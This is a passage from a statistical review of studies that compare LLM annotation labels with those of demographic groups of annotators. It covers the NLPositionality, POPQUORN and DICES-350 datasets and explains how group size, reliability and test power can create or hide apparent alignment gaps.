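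The opposite mistake is to treat two significant correlations as different because one is slightly higher. Santy and colleagues write that GPT-4 shows stronger alignment with Asian Americans than with White people on hate speech, based on correlations of 0.39 and 0.38. The gap before rounding could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.02.

The formula from the drug example doesn't apply directly here, because both correlations use the same model labels and largely the same posts. This overlap makes the gap more stable, especially if the two groups judge posts alike. But even if their averages correlated at 0.9, the gap's standard error would be about 0.025, more than twice the gap. The ranking of Asian above White annotators could easily be due to chance.

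A few gaps in the study are too large to dismiss this way. The Dynahate labels correlated at 0.70 with the labels from native English speakers and at 0.46 with those from non-native speakers. This gap is about four standard errors, even ignoring the overlap between the posts, so the choice of posts is unlikely to explain it. But non-native speakers gave 1,020 labels and native speakers 3,622, so noisier averages may account for part of the gap. A different mix of volunteers could also change the result.

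### Demographics as a stand-in for perspective

Santy and colleagues acknowledge that demographics may not be the best measure of positionality, because beliefs vary within every group. They suggest that future studies measure people's attitudes directly, as Sap and colleagues did for beliefs about race. They also note that averages can hide individual differences and that they analyze only one trait at a time. Separate rankings by gender and ethnicity, for example, don't show where Black women in particular would rank.

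NLPositionality also warns that results from a few participants may not generalise to a whole group. Its volunteers all had internet access and chose to take a test about AI, so they don't represent the population of the world or even of their own countries.

In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) raise another problem with demographic forms. They object that researchers record a trait once, at recruitment, and assume that the person draws on the related knowledge whenever they read a post. In their experiment, 104 annotators labelled ambiguous hate speech about immigration, religion and gender. When the researchers drew out annotators' own experiences, the annotators were more sensitive to harm and relied less on the literal text. The experience they cited was often not the one the researchers had screened for. The same group's average may therefore depend on how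 the task is presented.

### Later uses of the method

Researchers still cite the study's conclusion, sometimes in stronger terms than its results support. Draetta, Lo and colleagues (2025) write in *Testing LLMs' Sensitivity to Sociodemographics in Offensive Speech Detection* that it uncovered "a strong alignment" with Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. But on hate speech, GPT-4's correlations with the supposedly favoured groups were only about 0.4. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, found that three later models agreed less often with White, male and college-educated annotators in the same hate speech data.

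In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue that "bias" implies a neutral standard from which a model deviates, and that most uses of language models have no such standard. They prefer to ask what position a model's output reflects. In their account, that position builds up in layers, from the training data and later tuning to the system prompt, the application and the conversation. If so, a correlation describes a model in one set-up, and a different prompt could change the ranking.

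*Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism* gives an example of such a change. This 2025 study prompted models to judge sexism from the viewpoint of people with given demographic profiles, then correlated their answers with the labels of different gender and age groups. Llama-3.1-8B's answers were closer to men's labels when the prompts specified only gender, but closer to women's when the prompts also specified age.

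## POPQUORN: one dataset, different answers about which group a model matches

NLPositionality relied on volunteers, and the groups with the highest correlations had usually given the most labels. POPQUORN, a dataset that Pei and Jurgens released in 2023, has annotators who match the US population by age, sex and race. Even so, two teams used it to study whose judgments models match and got different answers about women and about Asian annotators. Both found models further from Black annotators than from White ones. But a representative US sample contains few Black people, so their average rating of an item comes from only a few labels and is noisy. That noise can produce part of such a gap even if a model is equally close to both groups.

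### The dataset

Pei and Jurgens recruited 1,484 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They collected 45,000 annotations on four tasks:

| Task | Annotations | Annotators | Items | Annotations per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how offensive a Reddit comment is | 13,036 | 262 | 1,500 | 8.7 |
| Rate how polite an email is | 25,042 | 506 | 3,718 | 6.7 |
| Answer a question about a passage | 4,576 | 459 | 1,000 | 4.6 |
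| Rewrite an email to be more polite | 2,346 | 257 | 1,429 | 1.6 |

The annotator counts add up to 1,484, so the comments and the emails appear to have had different raters. Studies of which group a model matches use these two tasks, both rated on a scale from 1 to 5.

Each person in the offensiveness task rated 50 comments. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29, compared with 0.35 in a small pilot. Pei and Jurgens controlled for gender, age and education and found that Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive than White annotators did. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

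The comments came from Ruddit, an older dataset whose annotators had already scored them. White annotators' averages correlated at 0.66 with the Ruddit scores, and Black and Asian annotators' averages at only about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens took this as a sign that Ruddit's annotators were probably White. This comparison didn't involve language models, but it shares a weakness with many that do, because the White averages are based on far more labels.

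### Correlations with each group

Sun, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning with Whom?*, asked four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the comments and emails, then correlated the models' ratings with each group's average ratings. The correlations were higher for White annotators than for Black or Asian ones, and slightly higher for women than for men. They concluded that the models have racial and gender biases, but reported no test of the differences between the correlations.

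They also noticed that the models correlated less with the average ratings of men or women alone than with the average over everyone. They inferred that men and women rate differently and that the differences balance out in the overall average. A simpler explanation is that an average over men uses about half as many labels as an average over everyone.

### How group size changes a correlation

A group score is the group's true score (the average over everyone in it) plus noise from having only a few annotators. Its *reliability* is the share of its variation that would recur if new annotators from the same group judged the same items.

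If a single label has reliability R, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k labels:

reliability = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Noise in the group score lowers its correlation with the model:

observed r = true r × √reliability

Here the true r is the correlation between the model's labels and the group's true scores. Any noise in the model's own labels lowers its correlation with every group in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

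For the offensiveness task, the published alpha of 0.29 can stand in for R, since alpha also compares the disagreement about each comment with the variation across all comments. Alipour and colleagues count 12,088 labels on the 1,500 comments, 79% from White annotators and 13% from Black annotators. That is about 6.4 White annotators per comment. Only 1,003 comments have any Black annotators, and those have about 1.6 each. The reliability is therefore

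- 6.4 × 0.29 / (1 + 5.4 × 0.29) = 0.72 for White annotators' averages, and
- 1.6 × 0.29 / (1 + 0.6 × 0.29) = 0.40 for Black annotators' averages.

If a model correlates at 0.67 with the White averages, its correlation with White annotators' true scores is 0.67/√0.72, or 0.79. If it is equally close to Black annotators' true scores, its observed correlation with their averages will be 0.79 × √0.40, or about 0.50. The observed correlations will then differ by 0.17 even though the model is equally close to both groups.

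The table extends this calculation to other groups and sets it beside the correlations that Alipour and colleagues later reported for GPT-4o mini.

| Group | Labels per comment | Reliability | r predicted from size alone | r reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.1 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| White | 6.4 | 0.72 | 0.67 (starting point) | 0.67 |
| Women | 4.2 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Men | 4.0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
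| Black | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Asian | 1.3 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Group size alone predicts that a model will correlate less with either gender than with all annotators together. Sun and colleagues attributed this pattern to differences between men and women. Group size also predicts the correlation for Asian annotators almost exactly, but the reported correlation for Black annotators is 0.08 lower than predicted.

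These predictions illustrate the effect of group size but don't estimate how much of the real gap comes from it. With an R of 0.2, the prediction for Black annotators would be 0.46, and with an R of 0.4 it would be 0.53. The calculation also assumes that every comment had the same number of Black annotators. If annotators were assigned to comments at random, more than half of the 1,003 comments had only one Black annotator, which lowers the prediction to about 0.47.

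The biggest assumption is that labels from every group are equally reliable. The averages for Black annotators have a standard deviation of 1.27 across comments, compared with 0.79 for White and 1.15 for Asian annotators. Averages of fewer labels should vary more, but under the same assumptions the standard deviation would be only about 1.1 for both smaller groups. Black annotators may have used more of the scale or agreed less with each other. If they agreed less, their averages are noisier than assumed in the table, which would lower the correlation further even if their typical view were no more distant from the model's.

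### Errors instead of correlations

The published version of the study (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025, *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*) covers nine models and replaces the correlation with the absolute difference between a model's rating and a group's average. A regression then estimates how much larger this error is for one group than for another, with a separate baseline for each comment or email so that a group doesn't seem further from the model merely because it rated harder items.

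On politeness, all nine models were significantly closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. On offensiveness, the results were less uniform than the paper's text suggests. Six models were significantly closer to White than to Black annotators, two showed no significant difference, and one, Tulu2-7B, was significantly closer to Black annotators.

The gender gap shrank. Five models were significantly closer to women on politeness, by 0.02 to 0.07 points. Only one model was significantly closer to women on offensiveness, and one significant result in nine tests could easily be a false positive.

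Changing the measure doesn't remove the effect of group size. Suppose half of a group would rate a comment 1 and the other half 3, and the model rates it 2, the group's true average. If the dataset contains one member of the group, the error is always 1. If it contains six, the error averages about 0.31, because their mean rating is usually near 2. A small group will therefore look further from the model even when the model matches its true average exactly. Men and women gave similar numbers of labels, so this affects the racial gaps much more than the gender gap.

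### One label at a time

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, used individual labels instead of group averages. They drew three labels at random for each comment and email, and measured how far each was from GPT-4o's or Claude's rating. Each distance involves one person's label, so the size of that person's group doesn't inflate it.

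Their regression included age, gender, race, occupation and education together. It gave each item its own baseline, as Sun and colleagues had done. It also gave each annotator a baseline, because some people's ratings are consistently further from a model's than others'.

Black annotators' ratings were further from the models' ratings than White annotators' were, by 0.19 to 0.22 points on offensiveness and 0.14 to 0.15 on politeness. Neither gender nor being Asian had a significant effect. On offensiveness, the distance also grew by about 0.01 points per year of age, so an age gap of a few decades could matter as much as race.

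On politeness, the largest effects were for education. Labels from annotators who had not finished high school were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from the models' than labels from people with other levels of education. But this group gave only 76 of the 11,151 labels. The average annotator gave about 22, so the result may be based on three or four people.

All the demographic traits together explained only 1 to 2% of the variation in distance. Adding the baselines for items and annotators raised this to about 31%.

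### Where the two studies disagree

Alipour and colleagues cite these two studies as having conflicting findings about women. The results for the most similar models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, show where the studies actually differ. A positive number means the first group named is further from the model. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Comparison | Sun and colleagues, GPT-4 | Schäfer and colleagues, GPT-4o |
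|---|---|---|
| *Offensiveness* | | |
| Black and White | 0.22 (0.03) | 0.22 (0.06) |
| Asian and White | 0.22 (0.04) | 0.09 (0.08) |
| Women and men | −0.04 (0.02) | 0.00 (0.04) |
| *Politeness* | | |
| Black and White | 0.11 (0.02) | 0.14 (0.05) |
| Asian and White | 0.17 (0.02) | −0.08 (0.07) |
| Women and men | −0.07 (0.01) | −0.05 (0.03) |

The studies agree about Black annotators and barely differ about women on politeness, where their estimates are less than one standard error apart. Only one of those two estimates is significant, but Gelman and Stern warned against reading that pattern as a contradiction.

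The difference in significance comes mainly from the standard errors. Schäfer and colleagues estimate that annotators' typical distance from GPT-4o on politeness has a standard deviation of 0.30, even among people with the same demographics. With about 250 men and 250 women, chance variation in who took part gives the gender gap a standard error of at least 0.30 × √(1/250 + 1/250), or about 0.027. Sun and colleagues' regression has no term for annotators, so it treats thousands of group averages as separate evidence although the same 500 or so people produced all of them. Their measure is different, so the 0.027 doesn't apply exactly, but their standard error of 0.012 is probably too small.

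The disagreement about Asian annotators is more substantial. On politeness, the two estimates are 0.25 apart, more than three times their combined standard error. Asian annotators are the smallest of the three racial groups in the data, which would inflate their distance from GPT-4 in Sun and colleagues' measure but not their distance from GPT-4o in Schäfer and colleagues' measure. The models, prompts and control variables also differ, so group size may not fully explain the disagreement.

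Group size can't account for the gap that Schäfer and colleagues found for Black annotators. Part of the gap may reflect Black annotators' higher offensiveness ratings, which averaged 2.10, compared with 1.87 for White annotators. A difference in average level changes the distance between a model's ratings and a group's, but not their correlation. This might also explain why one model in the other study was closer to Black annotators, since a model that rates comments harshly will be closer to people who do the same.

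### Comparing whole distributions

An average can hide disagreement within a group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, give the example of a comment rated by four men and four women. Two men gave it a 2 and two gave it a 3. Two women gave it a 1, one gave it a 3 and one gave it a 5. Both averages are 2.5, so a model that answers 2.5 looks equally close to both groups.

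They therefore compared the probabilities a model assigns to the five ratings with the share of a group's annotators who chose each one. Their measure, the *earth mover's distance*, is the share of labels that must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps moved. To turn the men's ratings into the women's, half of the labels move one step (from 2 to 1) and a quarter move two steps (from 3 to 5), so the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Dividing by the largest possible distance, 4, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.75.

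Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Eleven were base models, trained only to continue text, and twelve were trained further to follow instructions. The researchers used POPQUORN's ratings for offensiveness and politeness, and a third set of ratings for how intimate tweets are.

Most models were closer to White than to Black annotators, by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. The gender gaps averaged less than 0.01. On offensiveness, only nine of the twelve instruction-tuned models were closer to White than to Black annotators. On politeness, half of those twelve were closest to Asian annotators, whereas all nine of Sun and colleagues' models were significantly further from Asian than from White annotators.

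This measure also gives larger groups an advantage. If a group has one annotator for an item, all of its weight falls on a single rating, which a model's probabilities either match or miss, while the labels of six annotators usually cover several ratings. To remove this advantage, Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random label per group for each item and repeated the comparison 20 times. The gaps shrank substantially for base models, and a few reversed. They also shrank for instruction-tuned models, but the racial gap still favoured White annotators in every such model. Group size therefore inflated the racial gap in these data but did not account for all of it.

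### Asking a model to take a group's view

Occhipinti and colleagues found that asking instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black annotator usually made them less similar to Black annotators, especially on offensiveness. If the models were further from Black annotators because they answer as a White annotator would by default, the prompt should have brought them closer. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 above the overall average, but naming them in the prompt raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated comments 0.003 above the average, and naming women raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

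Some of the apparent improvements are hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 predicted Black annotators' offensiveness ratings better when the prompt asked how a Black person would rate the comment. But with that prompt it gave no valid rating for 71% of comments, compared with 1% when the prompt named no group, so the improvement applies only to the comments for which it gave valid ratings.

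Irrelevant details also change a model's ratings. When Schäfer and colleagues gave GPT-4o an annotator's demographic profile, its offensiveness ratings shifted by 0.19 points on average. When they gave it made-up details such as a height, a star sign and a house number, the ratings shifted by 0.20 to 0.29 points. A shift after a demographic prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has adopted a group's view, although the shifts did not differ notably between, say, one star sign and another.

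### Why 23 models are not 23 replications

Several studies have reused POPQUORN. Brown and colleagues included its offensiveness ratings, and *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* used 1,000 ratings from each of the two tasks. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested five more models on both tasks. Testing more models on POPQUORN adds no evidence about the groups, only about the models, because the annotators are still the same people.

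In the offensiveness task, Black annotators gave about 1,600 labels at 50 per person, so there were only roughly 32 of them. If those 32 happen to be stricter than Black Americans in general, or rated the comments less carefully than other annotators, that will affect every model's distance from "Black annotators".

On offensiveness, eight of Sun and colleagues' nine models were slightly closer to women than to men, though the difference was significant for only one. These results aren't independent, because all nine models were compared with the same men and women, and a quirk in who signed up could shift all nine in the same direction. A researcher who treated the models as nine independent tosses of a fair coin would calculate a probability of about 0.04 for a split at least this uneven, and might be misled into reporting a significant lean towards women.

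Testing more models can reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the models. Suppose chance differences in which annotators took part typically shift a gap by 0.04, and differences between models typically shift it by another 0.04. The standard error is √(0.04² + 0.04²), or 0.057, with one model and √(0.04² + 0.04²/23), or 0.041, with 23. With a thousand models, it would still be 0.040. With 23 models and four times as many annotators, it would fall to 0.022.

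The results from the 23 models show that the racial gap isn't limited to one company's system. But Occhipinti and colleagues' study is closer to three replications than to 23 as evidence about Black and White annotators, because it has three sets of raters: 251 people for the comments, 483 for the emails and 237 for the tweets. The average gap among instruction-tuned models favoured White annotators in all three sets, though it was only 0.023 on the comments.

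## DICES-350: shuffling the annotators' demographics

In POPQUORN, about eight people rated each comment, and often at most one of them was Black. In DICES-350, more than 100 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Each group's average is therefore based on several labels, and differences between groups can't come from seeing different conversations. Even so, when researchers shuffled the annotators' demographic profiles, they could not tell whether GPT-4 was closer to some groups than to others. The groups had only 11 members on average, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

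### One pool of annotators

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White annotators in each of three age groups. Recruiting this way avoids the shortage of labels from rare groups that *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* warns about.

In the conversations, other workers had tried to provoke LaMDA, a Google chatbot, into unsafe replies. Each annotator answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" made that annotator's label "unsafe". About 60% of the labels were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

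Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The filter affected some groups more than others, since 14 of the 19 were men and none were Latino. Movva and colleagues later used a looser filter and kept 112 people, so the studies below don't have exactly the same groups.

### Do members of a group agree with each other?

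Before comparing groups with a model, it helps to know whether they judge safety differently at all. Prabhakaran and colleagues designed GRASP to find out, and applied it to the 104 annotators who passed the first filter. It has three measures:

- *In-group cohesion* is the agreement among a group's members, measured here by Krippendorff's alpha.
- *Cross-group cohesion* is a similar measure for pairs made up of one member and one outsider.
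- The *group association index* is in-group cohesion divided by cross-group cohesion. Above 1, members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Below 1, they agree more with outsiders.

They tested each measure with a membership shuffle. These are the results for the groups that stand out:

| Group | Annotators | In-group | Cross-group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073* | 0.134* | 0.540* |
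| White women | 16 | 0.114* | 0.152* | 0.752* |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213* | 0.188 | 1.130* |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238* | 0.199** | 1.196* |
| White men | 9 | 0.218* | 0.173 | 1.262** |
| Multiracial women | 4 | 0.041 | 0.131 | 0.312 |

One asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05. Two mark a result that remains significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results and is less strict than Bonferroni's. On these measures, only White men's ratio and Latina women's cross-group cohesion remain significant after the correction. Asian women's low in-group agreement, the most striking of the results with p-values below 0.05, is no longer significant.

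Of the 60 results for 20 groups, 17 had a p-value below 0.05. If profiles had nothing to do with labels, we would expect about six, because the formula counts only shuffles on the same side as the real result and so gives a p-value below 0.05 about 10% of the time. Seventeen is well above six, but the results overlap heavily. For example, the ratio is calculated from the other two measures, and Latina women also count towards the results for Latino annotators.

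Grouping annotators by race alone would have hidden some of these patterns. White and Asian annotators have the same in-group agreement (0.145), but White men agree with each other much more than White women do, and Asian men (0.193) agree with each other much more than Asian women do.

Significance depends heavily on group size. The four multiracial women have the lowest in-group agreement of any group, 0.041, yet it isn't significant even before correction. The 16 Black women's agreement is much closer to the typical level of about 0.17, but it is significant. Agreement varies so widely across random groups of four that 0.041 isn't unusual, while it varies much less across random groups of 16.

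A group can also be cohesive without sharing a view of particular conversations. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute White men's cohesion to their choosing "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Two people who each label a random three-quarters of conversations safe will agree, on average, 62.5% of the time. Alpha corrects for this chance agreement, and White men stand out less on alpha than on simpler measures.

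*Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) also compared groups in DICES-350 with random groups of the same size, using only the labels about bias. It measured how far each group's labels split into opposing camps. By its formula, a positive score means that a group is more divided than random groups. Asian annotators scored 0.066 and Black annotators −0.043, which fits GRASP's finding of lower agreement among Asian annotators. But the paper's explanation of the signs is the reverse of what its formula implies.

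Their p-values can also make an ordinary score look unusual. A permutation test on random splits of the annotators took too much computing, so Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos used a t-test of whether the random splits' average score equals the real score. Suppose the random scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the real score is 0.02 above their average. About a third of random splits would score at least as high, so the real score is ordinary. Yet with 100 random splits, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.0001, and adding more splits makes it smaller.

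### GPT-4 and ten groups

Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 to analyse each conversation and then rate it from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe). They counted ratings of 3 or more as unsafe to match the annotators' binary labels. GPT-4's labels correlated at 0.59 with the share of annotators who called each conversation unsafe. The median annotator's labels correlated with that share at 0.51, so GPT-4's labels matched the overall view more closely than most individual annotators' labels did.

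That is a fairly low bar, because one person's labels are noisy. The average of three random annotators reached 0.72. GPT-4 also differed from the annotators in consistent ways. It rated 27 conversations safe that most annotators called unsafe, and in 17 of these the user wanted advice. In one, a user who was cheating on their wife asked what to do, and the chatbot recommended honest communication. GPT-4 rated the reply completely safe, but 77% of annotators called it unsafe. GPT-4 was stricter than the annotators about stereotypes and about replies that did not challenge a user's prejudice.

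Movva and colleagues then divided the annotators into ten groups by race and gender, and correlated GPT-4's ratings with each group's average. They shuffled the group memberships 5,000 times, and all ten real correlations fell within the middle 99% of the shuffled ones. They chose 99% because ten comparisons at that level have at most a 10% chance of any false positive.

This result is compatible with GRASP's, because two groups can judge conversations differently and still be equally close to a model. If one group is stricter than GPT-4 about medical advice and another is stricter by the same amount about legal advice, their labels will differ, but their correlations with GPT-4 may be the same.

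### What the test could have detected

The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a real difference of a given size exists. If a test has low power, a large p-value is only weak evidence that there is no such difference.

For Latina women, the shuffled correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.04. If GPT-4 really were less aligned with Latina women, so that a dozen of them would typically have a correlation of 0.49 with it instead of 0.54, their correlation would fall outside that range only about 10% of the time. This probability, the test's power, rises to about 50% for a difference of 0.10 and 90% for a difference of about 0.15.

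Movva and colleagues therefore describe the dataset as underpowered and the question as unresolved. They found the same with Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their results make a very large difference unlikely, such as GPT-4 correlating at 0.3 with Latina women and 0.54 with comparable random groups. A difference of 0.05 remains quite possible, and that is larger than many of the differences that determine the rankings in NLPositionality.

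The correlation between an individual annotator's labels and GPT-4's had a standard deviation of 0.107 across the whole pool. Within groups, the standard deviation ranged from 0.075 for Latina women to 0.132 for Asian men. If race and gender largely determined how well people agree with GPT-4, members of the same group would have similar correlations, and the standard deviations would be clearly lower within groups than across the whole pool.

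This is good evidence that people vary a lot for reasons other than race and gender, but it can't rule out modest group differences. If the groups' average correlations had a standard deviation of 0.04, the spread within groups would fall only from 0.107 to about 0.099. With a dozen people per group, an estimate of that spread is typically off by about 0.02, enough to hide the change.

### Predicting where groups disagree

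A correlation with one group's average mostly reflects the baseline all groups share. Movva and colleagues therefore also tested whether GPT-4 could predict how groups differ. They asked it which of two groups had rated a conversation as less safe, on a scale from 1 (group A, by a wide margin) to 5 (group B, by a wide margin). They then correlated its answers with the actual difference between the groups' averages.

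Subtracting one average from the other removes the baseline. If b is the baseline and s is a group's shift from it, then

(b + s for group B) − (b + s for group A) = (s for group B) − (s for group A).

Suppose the baseline accounts for 90% of the variation in each group's true scores, and shifts unrelated to the baseline account for the other 10%. A model that predicts the baseline perfectly but none of either group's shift will correlate at √0.9, or about 0.95, with both groups' scores, but at zero with the difference between them. A high correlation with the difference would therefore be much better evidence that a model captures a group's distinct view than a high correlation with that group's scores.

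GPT-4's predictions of how White annotators would differ from Black, Asian or Latino annotators were almost uncorrelated with the real differences, and none of the correlations was significant. Movva and colleagues also picked out conversations that the minority group had called unsafe more often than White annotators had, by more than 20 percentage points. GPT-4 predicted no more disagreement on these than on conversations where the groups differed by less than three points. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate conversations as a member of a particular group would, its ratings usually didn't change.

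But the real differences are also noisy. With about 25 people in each group and a third of all labels "unsafe", the difference on one conversation has a standard deviation of roughly 12 percentage points from chance alone. Even if two groups held identical views, around 15 to 20 of the 350 conversations would show a gap of more than 20 points in a given direction. The groups may therefore not really disagree on some of the conversations that GPT-4 failed to identify.

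How much this matters depends on the size of the true differences. If they have a standard deviation of 0.05 across conversations, even a perfect predictor would correlate at just under 0.4 with the measured differences, which a test on 350 conversations would easily detect. But if GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.3 with the true differences, the observed correlation would be about 0.11, and the test would detect it only a little over half the time. So the result is strong evidence that GPT-4 couldn't predict group disagreements well, but weaker evidence that it couldn't predict them at all.

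In a later study, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), researchers asked a model based on Google's Gemma to rate the safety of generated images. Its average rank correlation with the ratings of particular demographic groups was 0.024 when the prompt named no group and 0.23 when it named the group. The researchers describe the improvement as small and inconsistent. These correlations are with each group's ratings, not with the differences between groups, so the longer prompt may only have helped the model track the baseline.

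### Cohesion can look like alignment

The membership shuffle can reject the null hypothesis even when a model doesn't lean towards a group. It preserves the group's size, but not how much its members agree with each other. If the real group's members agree unusually often, their average contains less noise, which raises its correlation with any model that tracks the baseline.

Suppose 20 annotators hold exactly the same view of every conversation, and their labels differ only through random noise. The shared view has a variance of 1. The noise has a variance of 1 for the five members of group A and 4 for the other 15 people. A model's labels correlate at 0.6 with the shared view. Over a very large number of conversations, the model's correlation with the average of any five people is

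r = 0.6/√(1 + V),

where V is the variance of the noise in their average. For group A, V is 1/5, or 0.2, so r is 0.55. For five people from outside the group, V is 4/5, or 0.8, and r is 0.45. Mixed groups fall in between.

Group A has the highest correlation of the 15,504 possible groups of five from 20 people, so the p-value is 1/15,504, or about 0.00006. The test correctly rejects the null hypothesis that profiles are unrelated to labels, since members of A do label more consistently. But the model is no closer to A's view than to anyone else's, because everyone has the same view.

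In DICES-350, unusually low cohesion is more likely to mislead than unusually high cohesion. The average labels of two random halves of the annotators correlated at 0.95, which implies that a single person's labels have a reliability of about 0.25. With that reliability, GPT-4 should correlate at about 0.54 with the average of 12 random people, which is the middle of the interval for Latina women. If the 12 agreed perfectly, the correlation would rise only to about 0.60, still inside the interval. But if their labels had a reliability of 0.10, it would fall to about 0.45, close to the lower limit of 0.44. GPT-4 could therefore appear poorly aligned with a group just because the group's members disagree with each other. High cohesion could also hide a real difference by raising GPT-4's correlation with a group whose view it matches less well.

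A newer kind of test has a similar problem. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator. For each conversation, the test draws three people's labels and replaces one with the model's. The model passes if agreement among the three labels falls by no more than 10% of the original disagreement.

On DICES-350, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra narrowly failed in just one group, Latino annotators. These failures alone don't show that the models understand Latino annotators less well than others.

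However, Latino annotators also had the highest in-group agreement of any racial group in GRASP, at 0.215, compared with 0.145 for White annotators. Suppose a model's agreement with every individual is 0.08. Replacing one of three annotators with the model changes two of the three pairs, so agreement among Latino annotators falls from 0.215 to about (0.215 + 0.08 + 0.08)/3, or 0.125. The drop of 0.090 exceeds the permitted 0.079, so the model fails. Among White annotators, agreement falls from 0.145 to about 0.102. This drop of 0.043 is within the permitted 0.086, so the model passes. The same level of agreement with individuals can therefore give different results. By Gelman and Stern's reasoning, passing in one group and narrowly failing in another also doesn't show that the two groups differ.

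### How many annotators would be enough?

Aroyo and colleagues left the ideal number of annotators per conversation to future work. Later studies give very different numbers, partly because they address different questions.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that 20 annotators per item are enough to measure how divided people are, since larger numbers made their estimates only slightly more stable. But a group that makes up a tenth of those 20 will have about two members per item, and the paper's measure of division needs at least three.

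*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) examined how many labels it takes to tell a better model from a worse one. It found that, when the total number of labels is fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item can give more reproducible results than labeling more items with fewer labels each.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, added that the same people usually judge many items. They used DICES-350 to simulate two models, one that gave labels like the annotators' and a copy with 30% of its labels randomly changed. They then resampled the data in two ways, either keeping each person's labels together across conversations or drawing labels separately for each conversation, as if different people had judged each one.

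Ignoring who gave each label made the results look too certain. With 5,000 labels, the p-value for the difference in the two models' accuracy was 0.019 when the analysis ignored annotators' identities and 0.045 when it tracked them. With 1,000 labels, tracking identities raised the best number of annotators per conversation from 40 to 100 on one measure of error. Omar and colleagues' test also ignores annotators' identities, so it may understate the uncertainty when only a few people represent a group.

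These simulations compare models against a whole pool of annotators. Comparing groups takes more people, because each group needs enough members of its own. The interval for the 12 Latina women gives a rough idea of how many. The standard deviation of the shuffled correlations would have to fall from about 0.04 to 0.015 to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 at Movva and colleagues' 99% level. If the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, the group needs about seven times as many people, or about 85.

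Ten such groups would need 850 annotators. The median time per conversation in DICES-350 was two minutes, so each person would spend nearly 12 hours on the 350 conversations, and the whole study would take about 10,000 hours. Adding conversations instead of people would reduce the noise in each person's correlation with the model, but not the uncertainty about whether 12 Latina women are typical of Latina women in general.

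## Five datasets of offensive language: which group differences recur

DICES-350 had too few people in each group to show whether GPT-4 was closer to some groups than to others. Comparing several datasets gives a different kind of evidence, because a real difference should recur with other posts and other annotators. In a study of five datasets, models correlated more closely with White annotators than with Black annotators in all five. Most other gaps shrank, disappeared or reversed. But White annotators also gave more labels than Black annotators in every dataset, which could account for at least part of the gap.

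### From three datasets to five

*Demographic (Mis)Alignment of LLMs' Perception of Offensiveness*, a 2024 workshop paper, compared the labels of GPT-4-Turbo and two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B, with those of the annotators of three datasets. In permutation tests, the models' labels were significantly correlated with the labels of every group. The paper states that these tests "did not address the significance of differences between these correlations". Most of the differences were not significant in a bootstrap, but some systematic ones remained, particularly between Black and White annotators.

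Alipour and colleagues used the same three datasets and added two more. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Solar-10.7B. Each model answered the same question as the dataset's annotators, then briefly explained its rating.

| Dataset | Posts | Annotators | Labels | Labels per annotator | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 626 | 177 | 3,349 | 19 | 66% | 34% |
| Measuring Hate Speech (MHS) | 39,263 | 7,725 | 90,174 | 12 | 81% | 9% |
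| NLPositionality | 299 | 412 | 4,417 | 11 | 62% | 7% |
| POPQUORN | 1,500 | 243 | 12,088 | 50 | 79% | 13% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) | 44,232 | 280 | 109,349 | 391 | 83% | 4% |

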